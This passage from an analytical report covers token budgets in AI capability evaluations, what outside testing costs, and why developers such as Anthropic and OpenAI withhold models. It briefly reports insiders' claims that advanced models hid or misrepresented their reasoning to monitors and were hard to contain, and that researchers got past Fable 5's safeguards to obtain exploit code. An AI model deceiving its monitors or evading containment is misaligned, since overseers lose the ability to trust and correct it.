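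Attempts at a single task may not be independent either. The model may misread the instructions in the same way every time, or a missing tool, a fault in the test or a safeguard may make every attempt fail. But a model that remembers its earlier mistakes can do better than the formula predicts, which is one reason a single long attempt is sometimes a better use of tokens than many short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens across ten short attempts instead of using them all on one long attempt, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts.

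### What larger budgets revealed

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published tests with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical for hacking evaluations. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and the models solved about 8% of its tasks only after passing 10 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. McFadyen and colleagues then extended the comparison to other subjects, with six models and budgets well above the published ones:

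| Study | Test | Budget per attempt | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and Irregular | AISI's private hacking tasks | 10 million to 50 million tokens | About 8% of tasks newly solved |
| McFadyen and colleagues | FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
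| McFadyen and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues | HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains depend partly on the starting point. The usual budgets for the two software tests were already large, which left little to gain. When AISI instead raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on those tests rose by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because a single problem changes the score by more than eight points.

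AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. But without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it.

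The longest hacking tests need much larger token budgets. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on an undefended corporate network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI expects performance to keep improving with larger budgets.

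Other studies found less benefit from larger budgets. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, yet a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate, probably because it was using the tokens unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench but made no meaningful difference on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the defensive test and spent less than some of the models it beat.

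The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every release period. Models trained with more computing power scored higher at any inference budget. A large budget can therefore show what a released model is capable of, but it can't make that model match the developer's stronger one.

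### What outside testing costs

A single attempt is often cheap, but the total cost grows with the number of tasks, repeats and models. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's hacking suite would cost about $3,600 per model.

Tests of agents tend to cost more than older tests with short answers, because an agent may call the model dozens of times per task. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a relatively cheap software test, at several hundred dollars. Testing one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

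Broader comparisons soon become too expensive for small groups. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by the EvalEval Coalition, reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks. That paid for one run of each combination, and eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per run, so testing six models three times each would cost more than $150,000.

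Running fewer of a benchmark's tasks saves less than it used to. Researchers can cut the cost of some short-answer benchmarks 100-fold this way and still rank the models in nearly the same order, but the article puts the largest reduction for agent benchmarks at 2- to 3.5-fold.

Evaluators pay for testing in different ways. AISI has public funding, while ARC Prize used credits from OpenAI for some of its testing of the released o3 and o4-mini. *The Price of Progress* concludes that rising costs have put much of this work out of reach for academic groups and helped private companies such as Artificial Analysis take it over. Developers' credits let groups run tests they couldn't otherwise afford, but also make them dependent on the company they are testing.

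A well-funded outside evaluator can match a developer's spending on a small test. The leaderboard's $40,000 equals about 17 days of the median OpenAI researcher's usage in October 2026, at list prices. Matching a developer's spending on long tasks is much harder. On MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens. At Fable 5.2's input price, with no discount for repeated text, a billion tokens cost $8,000. Five attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $4 million, which is less than Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in an hour but far more than most outside groups can afford.

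Evaluators with enough money can still run short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, and they often share one connection with a usage cap. If every attempt in the 71-task example used its full 50 million tokens, the test would need almost 18 billion tokens, and finishing in five days would mean using about 2.5 million a minute without a break. METR's time horizon evaluations involve about 1,000 runs and usually take at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks and staff have to check for cheating.

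New tasks can cost more than running the model. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, considered building a harder hacking test from unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would have to bid against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's.

### Choosing a budget and reading the curve

The budget should reflect what the person or organisation of concern could spend on one success. A casual user might spend only a few dollars, but a criminal group, a government or the developer itself could spend thousands. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord points out that someone seeking information about biological weapons may need a model to perform well on only a few tasks. That person can concentrate a large budget on them, so the average customer's spending is a poor guide.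 The budget should also allow for falling prices.

Human wages are a useful reference when setting a budget. METR valued expert labour at $150 an hour in its training-speed study, so a 20-hour job would cost $3,000. A test that stops the model after $10 allows it only 0.3% of that. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR researchers on joelbkr's newsletter, recommends spending until performance levels off or the model has cost more than a person would. A high limit may not be enough, though. According to the post, several models stopped on their own after two to four hours on a benchmark that allows ten.

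The next step is to test at several budgets, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.5, 5 and 50 million tokens. The cheapest way is to run every attempt at the largest budget and record how many tokens each success took. The evaluator can then calculate the score at any smaller budget without new runs. METR's note warns that this can mislead if the model knows its budget, because it may plan differently with a large budget than with a small one.

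The slope at the right-hand end of the curve shows whether the largest budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it from the last doubling:

slope = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Suppose two models both score 30% with 50 million tokens, but with 25 million the first scores 25% and the second 30%. Doubling the tokens raised the first model's score by 5 points, which is a rate of about 17 points per tenfold increase in tokens (log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3). It was still improving when the test stopped, so its 30% is a lower bound, and the evaluator should report it as "at least 30%". The second model had stopped improving, so 30% is a reasonable estimate of what it can do in that set-up.

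McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens as a plateau. By that standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, a single chance success can change whether a curve counts as a plateau. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, one extra success during the last doubling in tokens gives a slope of 0.9, and two give 1.9.

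A plateau can also come from the test itself, because a time limit, a step limit or a poor scaffold may stop a model that could have gone further. Evaluators should therefore record why each failed attempt ended. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, nearly all the failures ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, so more tokens would probably not have helped. Running out of tokens suggests, but doesn't prove, that the budget was too small, as the Cybench result shows.

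Irregular suggests another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, but it may be too low for a test of dangerous capabilities, because a determined attacker might pay much more for a success.

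The evaluator should publish the whole curve, the feedback the model received and why attempts ended, along with the usual record of the configuration. Noam Brown argues in his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. He wants developers to account for realistic high spending in their preparedness frameworks, the policies they use to judge dangerous capabilities.

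If the curve is still rising when the money runs out, extending it as a straight line can give badly wrong predictions. Under the repeated-attempt formula with p = 2%, going from one attempt to ten raises success from 2% to 18%. With attempts plotted on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through those points predicts 35% for 100 attempts, but the true figure is 87%. A line through the results for 10 and 100 attempts predicts 155% for 1,000, which is impossible.

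METR's researchers expected scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to level off quickly as they gave the models more attempts, but the scores kept rising. AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs. Until such methods have a record of success, an extrapolation can justify running a larger test but can't replace it. An extrapolation also applies only to the model whose results it uses. AISI found that newer models gained more than older ones when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, so a released model's curve may underestimate how much its successor would gain from the same increase.

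## Finding out why a model was held back

Outside evaluators can't test a model that isn't on offer, however much they spend, but the developer's reason for holding it back gives some idea of what they are missing. A model that costs too much to serve may be better than the public one at everything, and a cheaper equivalent will probably follow. A developer that fears misuse may instead sell the same model with a few subjects blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

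In simplified form, a developer gains from a release if:

revenue > inference cost + expected cost of harm + advantage lost to rivals + cost of finishing the product

Each term on the right is a possible reason for holding a model back. Inference cost differs from the others because it rises with sales, so a developer can cover it by charging more. Cost therefore explains a high price or a tight usage limit more easily than a refusal to sell. The exception is when chips are so scarce, or buyers so few, that the developer would gain more by using the chips for something else.

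| Reason | Evidence that would favour it | What outsiders can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Inference cost | High prices or small quotas that apply to every subject; wider access after efficiency gains or new chips | A cheaper model with similar scores, often within a year or two |
| Danger of misuse or misbehaviour | Limits that depend on the subject or the user, whatever the user pays; wider access after new safeguards | Good information about ordinary work, little about dangerous subjects |
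| Competitive advantage | Heavy use by staff, no sale at any price, and limits on uses that would help rivals | Possibly no release at all |
| Unfinished product work | A developer that calls the model an experiment and later sells a version with further training | A later model that may behave differently |

Some evidence fits more than one reason for holding a model back. Fable 5's classifiers against distillation protect Anthropic's lead, but Anthropic justified them by the risk that rivals would copy the model's abilities and release them without safeguards.

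Companies also have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Citing danger makes a company look responsible and its model look powerful, whereas admitting to a shortage of chips may worry investors. Few companies would tell their customers that they are keeping the best model for themselves. Prices, dates and who gets access are usually better evidence than the company's stated reason.

A reason for holding back a model is sufficient if it alone would have kept the model from the public, and contributory if it only delayed or narrowed the release. To tell which, it helps to ask whether the developer would have released the model if it had been free to run, and whether the developer would have released it if it had been harmless.

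### Claude Mythos, from the leak to general release

Anthropic had written about both cost and danger before it announced Mythos. In March 2026, it accidentally left nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft launch post, where anyone could find them. The draft described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Anthropic wrote that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that the company was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release" (The Decoder, 2026, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*). The drafts also described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Anthropic planned to start with a small group of customers working on security and then widen access through the API.

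The drafts are good evidence that Anthropic was worried about cost, but the company called them early versions of content it was considering, so they don't establish its final policy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was being deliberate about the release because of how capable the model was.

Anthropic was short of computing capacity at the time. Its annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, The Information reported, and its products had become less reliable because server capacity had not kept up with demand. The Decoder noted that some observers doubted whether the company could serve such a large model widely. OpenAI also told investors in an April memo that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, putting its 2025 total at 1.4 gigawatts, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had an interest in making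 that claim because both companies were preparing to go public.

Anthropic stressed the model's dangers when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. In the system card, it said it had decided against general release "largely" because of the model's cyber capabilities, which included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. It also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, had not required this decision. The main concern was misuse by outsiders. Anthropic's own staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems.

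Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists a price for selected partners of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each of the roughly 50 initial organisations. The same credits would have given a million subscribers a one-time allowance of 800,000 output tokens each. Cost was therefore a serious obstacle to including the model in ordinary subscriptions, but not to selling it by the token.

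The White House cited concerns about both computing and security when it opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "compute is not a constraint". The reply is consistent with the leaked drafts, because the plan would have brought the total to only about 120 organisations, and serving the public would have taken far more computing.

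In late May, Anthropic cited "swift progress" on safeguards and promised a wide release within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). It released Fable 5 on 9 June. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

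The price had also fallen by 60%, although Fable 5 still cost twice as much as Opus 4.8:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could buy it | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Selected partners | $25 | $125 |
| June | Fable 5 | The public | $10 | $50 |
| June | Mythos 5 | Selected partners | $10 | $50 |
| September | Fable 5.1 | The public | $10 | $50 |
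| November | Fable 5.2 | The public | $8 | $40 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | $8 | $40 |

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic kept the base price the same in September but charged 75% less for reusing text that the model had already processed. The cut helps most with long-running agents.

At the June launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, so partners got at least similar performance for 40% of the price. This fits the greater efficiency promised in the drafts, but Anthropic could also have cut the price by accepting a smaller profit. By June the safeguards had improved and the price had fallen, so we can't tell from the release date alone which mattered more.

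The November prices are more informative. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Mythos at the same price as the public Fable 5.2, which has the same weights, but only vetted organisations can buy Mythos. The danger of misuse is therefore enough to keep a Mythos model with reduced safeguards off the open market, however cheap it becomes.

Cost was probably a contributing factor in Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in the spring. If the model had been harmless, Anthropic could have sold access to anyone by the token and left the model out of subscriptions until the company had more chips. It did much the same with Fable 5 in June, when it planned to charge subscribers extra after two weeks.

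### The government order of June 2026

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launching them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that an export control directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company shut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

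The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic argued that this did not justify a recall. In its tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

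The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, but the shortage of capacity immediately began to limit access again. For the first week, subscribers could use only half of their weekly usage limits on it, and after that they needed credits.

For more than two weeks, an evaluator with an ordinary account could not have tested either model at any price, even though Anthropic wanted to sell them. They were unavailable because the government, not Anthropic, considered them dangerous.

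### GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew over cost

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a much clearer case of a model held back by cost. OpenAI launched it on 27 February 2025 as a research preview and charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 and 15 times the prices for GPT-4o, then its standard model. In the launch announcement, OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as very large and compute-intensive, and warned that it might not keep the model in the API because it had to balance serving existing models against building new ones. Customers on the cheaper paid plan for ChatGPT had to wait for access because, according to chief executive Sam Altman, the company had run out of GPUs, the chips that run its models.

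On 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and gave them three months to stop using GPT-4.5. It said it was making the change because GPT-4.1 performed as well or better in many important respects, at much lower cost and with less delay. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API in July but kept it in ChatGPT for some paying customers.

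Cost was reason enough to withdraw the model in this case. OpenAI had already judged the model safe enough to sell and had built a product around it, and rivals had been able to use it for months. The case also shows that a model that is expensive to run can be withdrawn even if its price is high.

After July, outsiders could no longer run automated tests on GPT-4.5. An evaluator who wanted to check an earlier result had to use ChatGPT, which had usage limits and possibly hidden instructions. GPT-4.5 didn't give OpenAI a secret lead over the public, since OpenAI's launch figures showed a smaller reasoning model beating it at mathematics.

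### Model 2, which Anthropic kept without a clear reason

Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 in its periodic risk report, which covers all its models, and wrote that it had no current plans to release the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Model 2 appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, and staff used both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains and tests without intending to release them.

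That answer puts Model 2 in a category but doesn't explain why Anthropic chose not to sell it. Unfinished product work is a plausible reason, because an exploratory version may lack the safeguards and training that a product needs, and Anthropic could put the same improvements into a later release. But the model was good enough for staff to use heavily, so Anthropic may also have kept it for competitive advantage. Anthropic mentioned neither running cost nor danger in its statement to Axios. Without more information, an evaluator should record that the company gave no specific reason, and not assume that the model was too expensive or too dangerous.

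At about the same time, OpenAI was more specific about why it was delaying GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that the company was slowing the release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI later released the model.

### Staff who doubt that internal models can be released

Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reports that by November 2026 many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies.

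The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

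One proposal is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. An evaluator might then see excellent results from a product but have no way to test the model behind it.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to allow for more security.

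Neither response denies that staff have these doubts, but all the sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't report how many work at each company or what share of their colleagues agree. The article is good evidence of a serious debate, but not of a decision by either company to withhold a particular model permanently. These sources describe control as the obstacle, and cheaper inference wouldn't remove it.

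### Whether companies will keep more models to themselves

A company could also stop releasing its best models because it gains more from using them itself, as Stix and colleagues argued. Those gains can compound, because each model helps build a better one. If the company that finishes first takes most of the market, a longer lead may be worth more than current sales. Keeping the model internal also hides it from competitors and from outside oversight.

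The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects this incentive to grow. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that does little for AI research. Staff have to build classifiers and user interfaces, secure the model on partners' cloud servers, and handle legal and public relations questions. They also have to train the model for tasks such as designing slides, which the company's researchers hardly need. The faster AI research moves, the more progress a company gives up by assigning people to this work.

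Patel also expects that once new models can replace white-collar workers, each release could provoke a backlash from the public or the government, while internal use would attract less attention. Current revenue would also be small compared with what a company might earn by being first to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. In the formula above, the advantage lost to rivals and the cost of finishing the product both grow, so a company might keep a model internal even if inference were free.

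Patel, who wants a rule that ties internal use to public release, also doesn't think danger justifies withholding a model from the public while using it to build its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, Patel argues, they can't be relied on to catch it sabotaging the next model. This is persuasive about misbehaviour by the model, which may do even more damage inside an AI company than outside. It is less persuasive about misuse by people, because a company can choose and supervise its staff, whereas a public model has to withstand many determined strangers. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly over misuse, so letting its own staff use the model was consistent with that concern. If a company cites misbehaviour but still relies on the model for research, competitive advantage is probably part of the reason it withheld the model.

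The need for revenue gives companies a reason not to hold models back. Customers or investors have to cover Anthropic's computing bill of more than $100 million a day. About a week before launching Fable 5, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and it released two further versions over the next five months. If a company stops improving its public models, its customers can move to a rival.

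Falling prices also raise the cost of holding a model back, because once customers can afford a capability, a company that withholds it gives up profitable sales.

But revenue only gives a company a reason to sell a competitive model, which need not be its best. It can sell an older model, or one distilled from a stronger internal model, and use its strongest for research. When several companies have similarly capable models, competition forces each to sell something near its best. Patel's forecast is most plausible for a company with a long lead, which could satisfy its customers with a model far below its best.

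### When inference cost decides what outsiders see

Inference cost usually limits how much of a model people can use, and less often keeps them from using it at all. It did keep developers from using GPT-4.5 after July 2025 and, for the most part, subscribers from using Google's gold-medal Deep Think.

Cost alone can also keep a capability from subscribers but not from people who pay by the token. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares a 36-hour research run at an AI company, which uses 31 million tokens, with a $200-a-month subscription, which allows about 3 million in the same time. At list prices, the larger run costs about $1,250. A subscriber would miss whatever the model achieves with the extra tokens, but a modestly funded evaluator could buy the extra tokens if the model were on sale.

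For other models, cost was one of several causes. It gave Anthropic a reason to delay the general release of Mythos, but the danger of misuse would have stopped a release without safeguards anyway. Cost was only one of the differences between OpenAI's two versions of o3.

Cost played no part in Fable 5's fallback on hacking requests, the government's order in June or the vetting of Mythos 5.2's customers, and an evaluator could not have avoided any of these restrictions by spending more. There is too little public evidence to tell whether cost was a reason for holding back Model 2.

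An evaluator can partly test whether cost held back the stronger model by asking the developer to quote a price for access that covers the computing diverted from other uses. If the developer agrees to sell, cost was probably the main barrier. If it refuses at any price, the evaluator should ask which safeguard or product work is missing, and whether staff are already using the model.

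## Estimating how far internal models are ahead

If a developer won't sell access to its strongest model at any price, outsiders have to use what the developer discloses to estimate how far that model is ahead of public ones. They can measure the time between internal use and public release, or compare the internal and public models' scores on a capability index or success rates on the developer's own work. These measures can produce very different estimates for the same model.

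Calendar lag can be calculated from two dates, but it doesn't measure how much better the newer model is. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, when the best model available to its customers was 19 days old. Yet Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's capability index, according to an estimate from a graph in the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*. A gain of that size had previously taken roughly six months.

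A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Anthropic's index is a modified version of Epoch AI's that fixes Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130. An index makes it easier to compare models tested on different benchmarks, but it can hide a large improvement in one subject. Willison (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index when OpenAI launched it in September 2026, the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of hacking capability. With the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

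Testing a model on the developer's own work gives the most direct evidence of whether it can speed up AI research. But only the developer can run this test, and the result depends heavily on which problems it chooses.

### Anthropic's August 2026 figures

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 covers two internal models. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so an unreleased model isn't always a stronger one. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

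The report gives results for Model 2 on the capability index and on CoBench, a test built from faults that Anthropic's engineers had already diagnosed. For each problem, the model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from before the diagnosis, and must find the root cause. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers identified. The scores below come from 449 problems, according to the Chinese news report *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026).

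| Model | Who could use it | CoBench score | Position on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Staff and selected partners | 54.8% | More than 1.5 points below Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5 | Staff and selected partners; the public as Fable 5, with safeguards | 50.3% | The reference point |
| Model 2 | Staff only | 62.8% | About 1.5 points above Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error |

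Anthropic also gives a reference level of 85% on CoBench. In its September system card, it says that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and potentially much higher. The level isn't the score of a human engineer, and a model that reached it might still be unable to do the job, since research also involves choosing which problems to work on. Commentators have interpreted the level in different ways, and thezvi describes it as representing a model that could fully replace the research staff.

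### Why one measure shows a month and the other much more

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index had been rising by about 15.7 points a year. At that rate, a lead of 1.5 points equals about five weeks of progress, which agrees with thezvi's estimate of about a month. The uncertainty is much larger than the lead, which could be anywhere from nothing to several months. In September, Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 159.5 on the index, with a 95% interval from 156.3 to 165.5, a range equal to about seven months of progress. The difference between two models is probably less uncertain, because they share many benchmarks. But Model 2 had not been through the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so the index had less data for it.

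Model 2's lead of 12.5 percentage points over Mythos 5 on CoBench is more certain. If every problem counts as either right or wrong, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 3.3 points. The lead is nearly four times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Model 2 may do better on CoBench because it is a specialist, as thezvi guesses. Its developers did not need to give it the general skills that a product requires. A model that improves greatly at diagnosing faults in Anthropic's systems, but hardly at all in chemistry or law, will gain little on an index that covers many subjects.

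The choice of problems also makes the CoBench lead look larger. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which removed many of the easy ones. If it had kept another 449 problems that every model always solves, Model 2 would have scored 81.4% and Mythos 5 about 75.2%, and the lead would have been 6.3 points instead of 12.5. General benchmarks often contain many problems that all the best models can solve, so an index based on them may barely move even when models improve. As Axios reported, Anthropic acknowledges that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements.

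A large lead in percentage points may represent a short time. VibeCodeHQ, a website that summarises figures from Anthropic, reports that Claude's success rate on open-ended engineering problems rose by 50 points in the six months to May 2026. At that rate, a gain of 12.5 points would take about six weeks. CoBench uses different problems, and its scores may rise more slowly because Anthropic removed the easy ones. There is no reliable way to convert the CoBench lead into months, partly because the two released models are in the wrong order.

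Mythos Preview, the older of those two, scored 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench, even though it was behind on the index. The gap is only 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. The selection of problems can't explain it, because leaving out the ones Preview solved reliably would tend to lower Preview's relative score. Mythos 5 may have been slightly worse at this kind of work despite being better overall.

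The token budget can also affect how models rank. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the cheaper Opus 5 on a later version of CoBench, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic suggested this may be because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations with the same budget. If Mythos 5 also stopped early, that could account for part of its lower score. The size of Model 2's lead depends on which restricted model it is compared with. It was 12.5 points ahead of the newest one but only 8 points ahead of the highest-scoring one.

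Customers seem to have caught up with Model 2 on the index very quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, three weeks before it disclosed Model 2. In the September figures, Opus 5 was 1.3 points ahead of Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as the public Fable 5.1, was 2.5 points ahead. These leads are similar to or larger than Model 2's lead of 1.5 points. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, which can shift every score. It also doesn't show that customers had a model as good as Model 2 at Anthropic's internal work.

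### How long models stay inside

The table below gives dates for major models of 2025 and 2026. Cells are blank where the date is unknown. "By" means the model existed on that date but may have been in use earlier.

| Model | Internal use | Restricted access | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | By December 2024 | December 2024, for outside testing | 16 April 2025, as a different model |
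| GPT-4.5 | | | 27 February 2025 |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | By 19 July 2025 | | |
| Google's Olympiad Deep Think | By 21 July 2025 | August 2025 | None; a faster variation on 1 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None; Fable 5 followed on 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | | 16 April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
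| Claude Opus 5 | | | 24 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By 14 August 2026 | | None planned |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | By 8 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's next-generation model | By 8 September 2026 | | |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic's "research" version of Claude | By November 2026 | | |

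Mythos Preview has the best-documented lag. Anthropic staff had an early version 42 days before the first partners did and 105 days before the public got a comparable model, Fable 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic publicly released Opus 4.7, which beat the leading public models from OpenAI and Google on several benchmarks. But the company acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) that Opus 4.7 still fell short of Mythos Preview. Customers may therefore not have a developer's best model even when it releases new ones regularly.

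Other information can narrow down some of the blank dates. Fable 5.1's training data run to June 2026, so the finished model can't have been in internal use for more than about three months before its release on 1 September. METR had ten business days to test the model's restricted counterpart before release, so some version existed at least two weeks before the launch.

It is unknown when OpenAI began using GPT-6 Astra internally, but the company was already delaying its release by 14 August. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised wider access within days. Astra became generally available through Amazon's cloud service on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI therefore had the model for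 at least 25 days before general availability, and possibly much longer.

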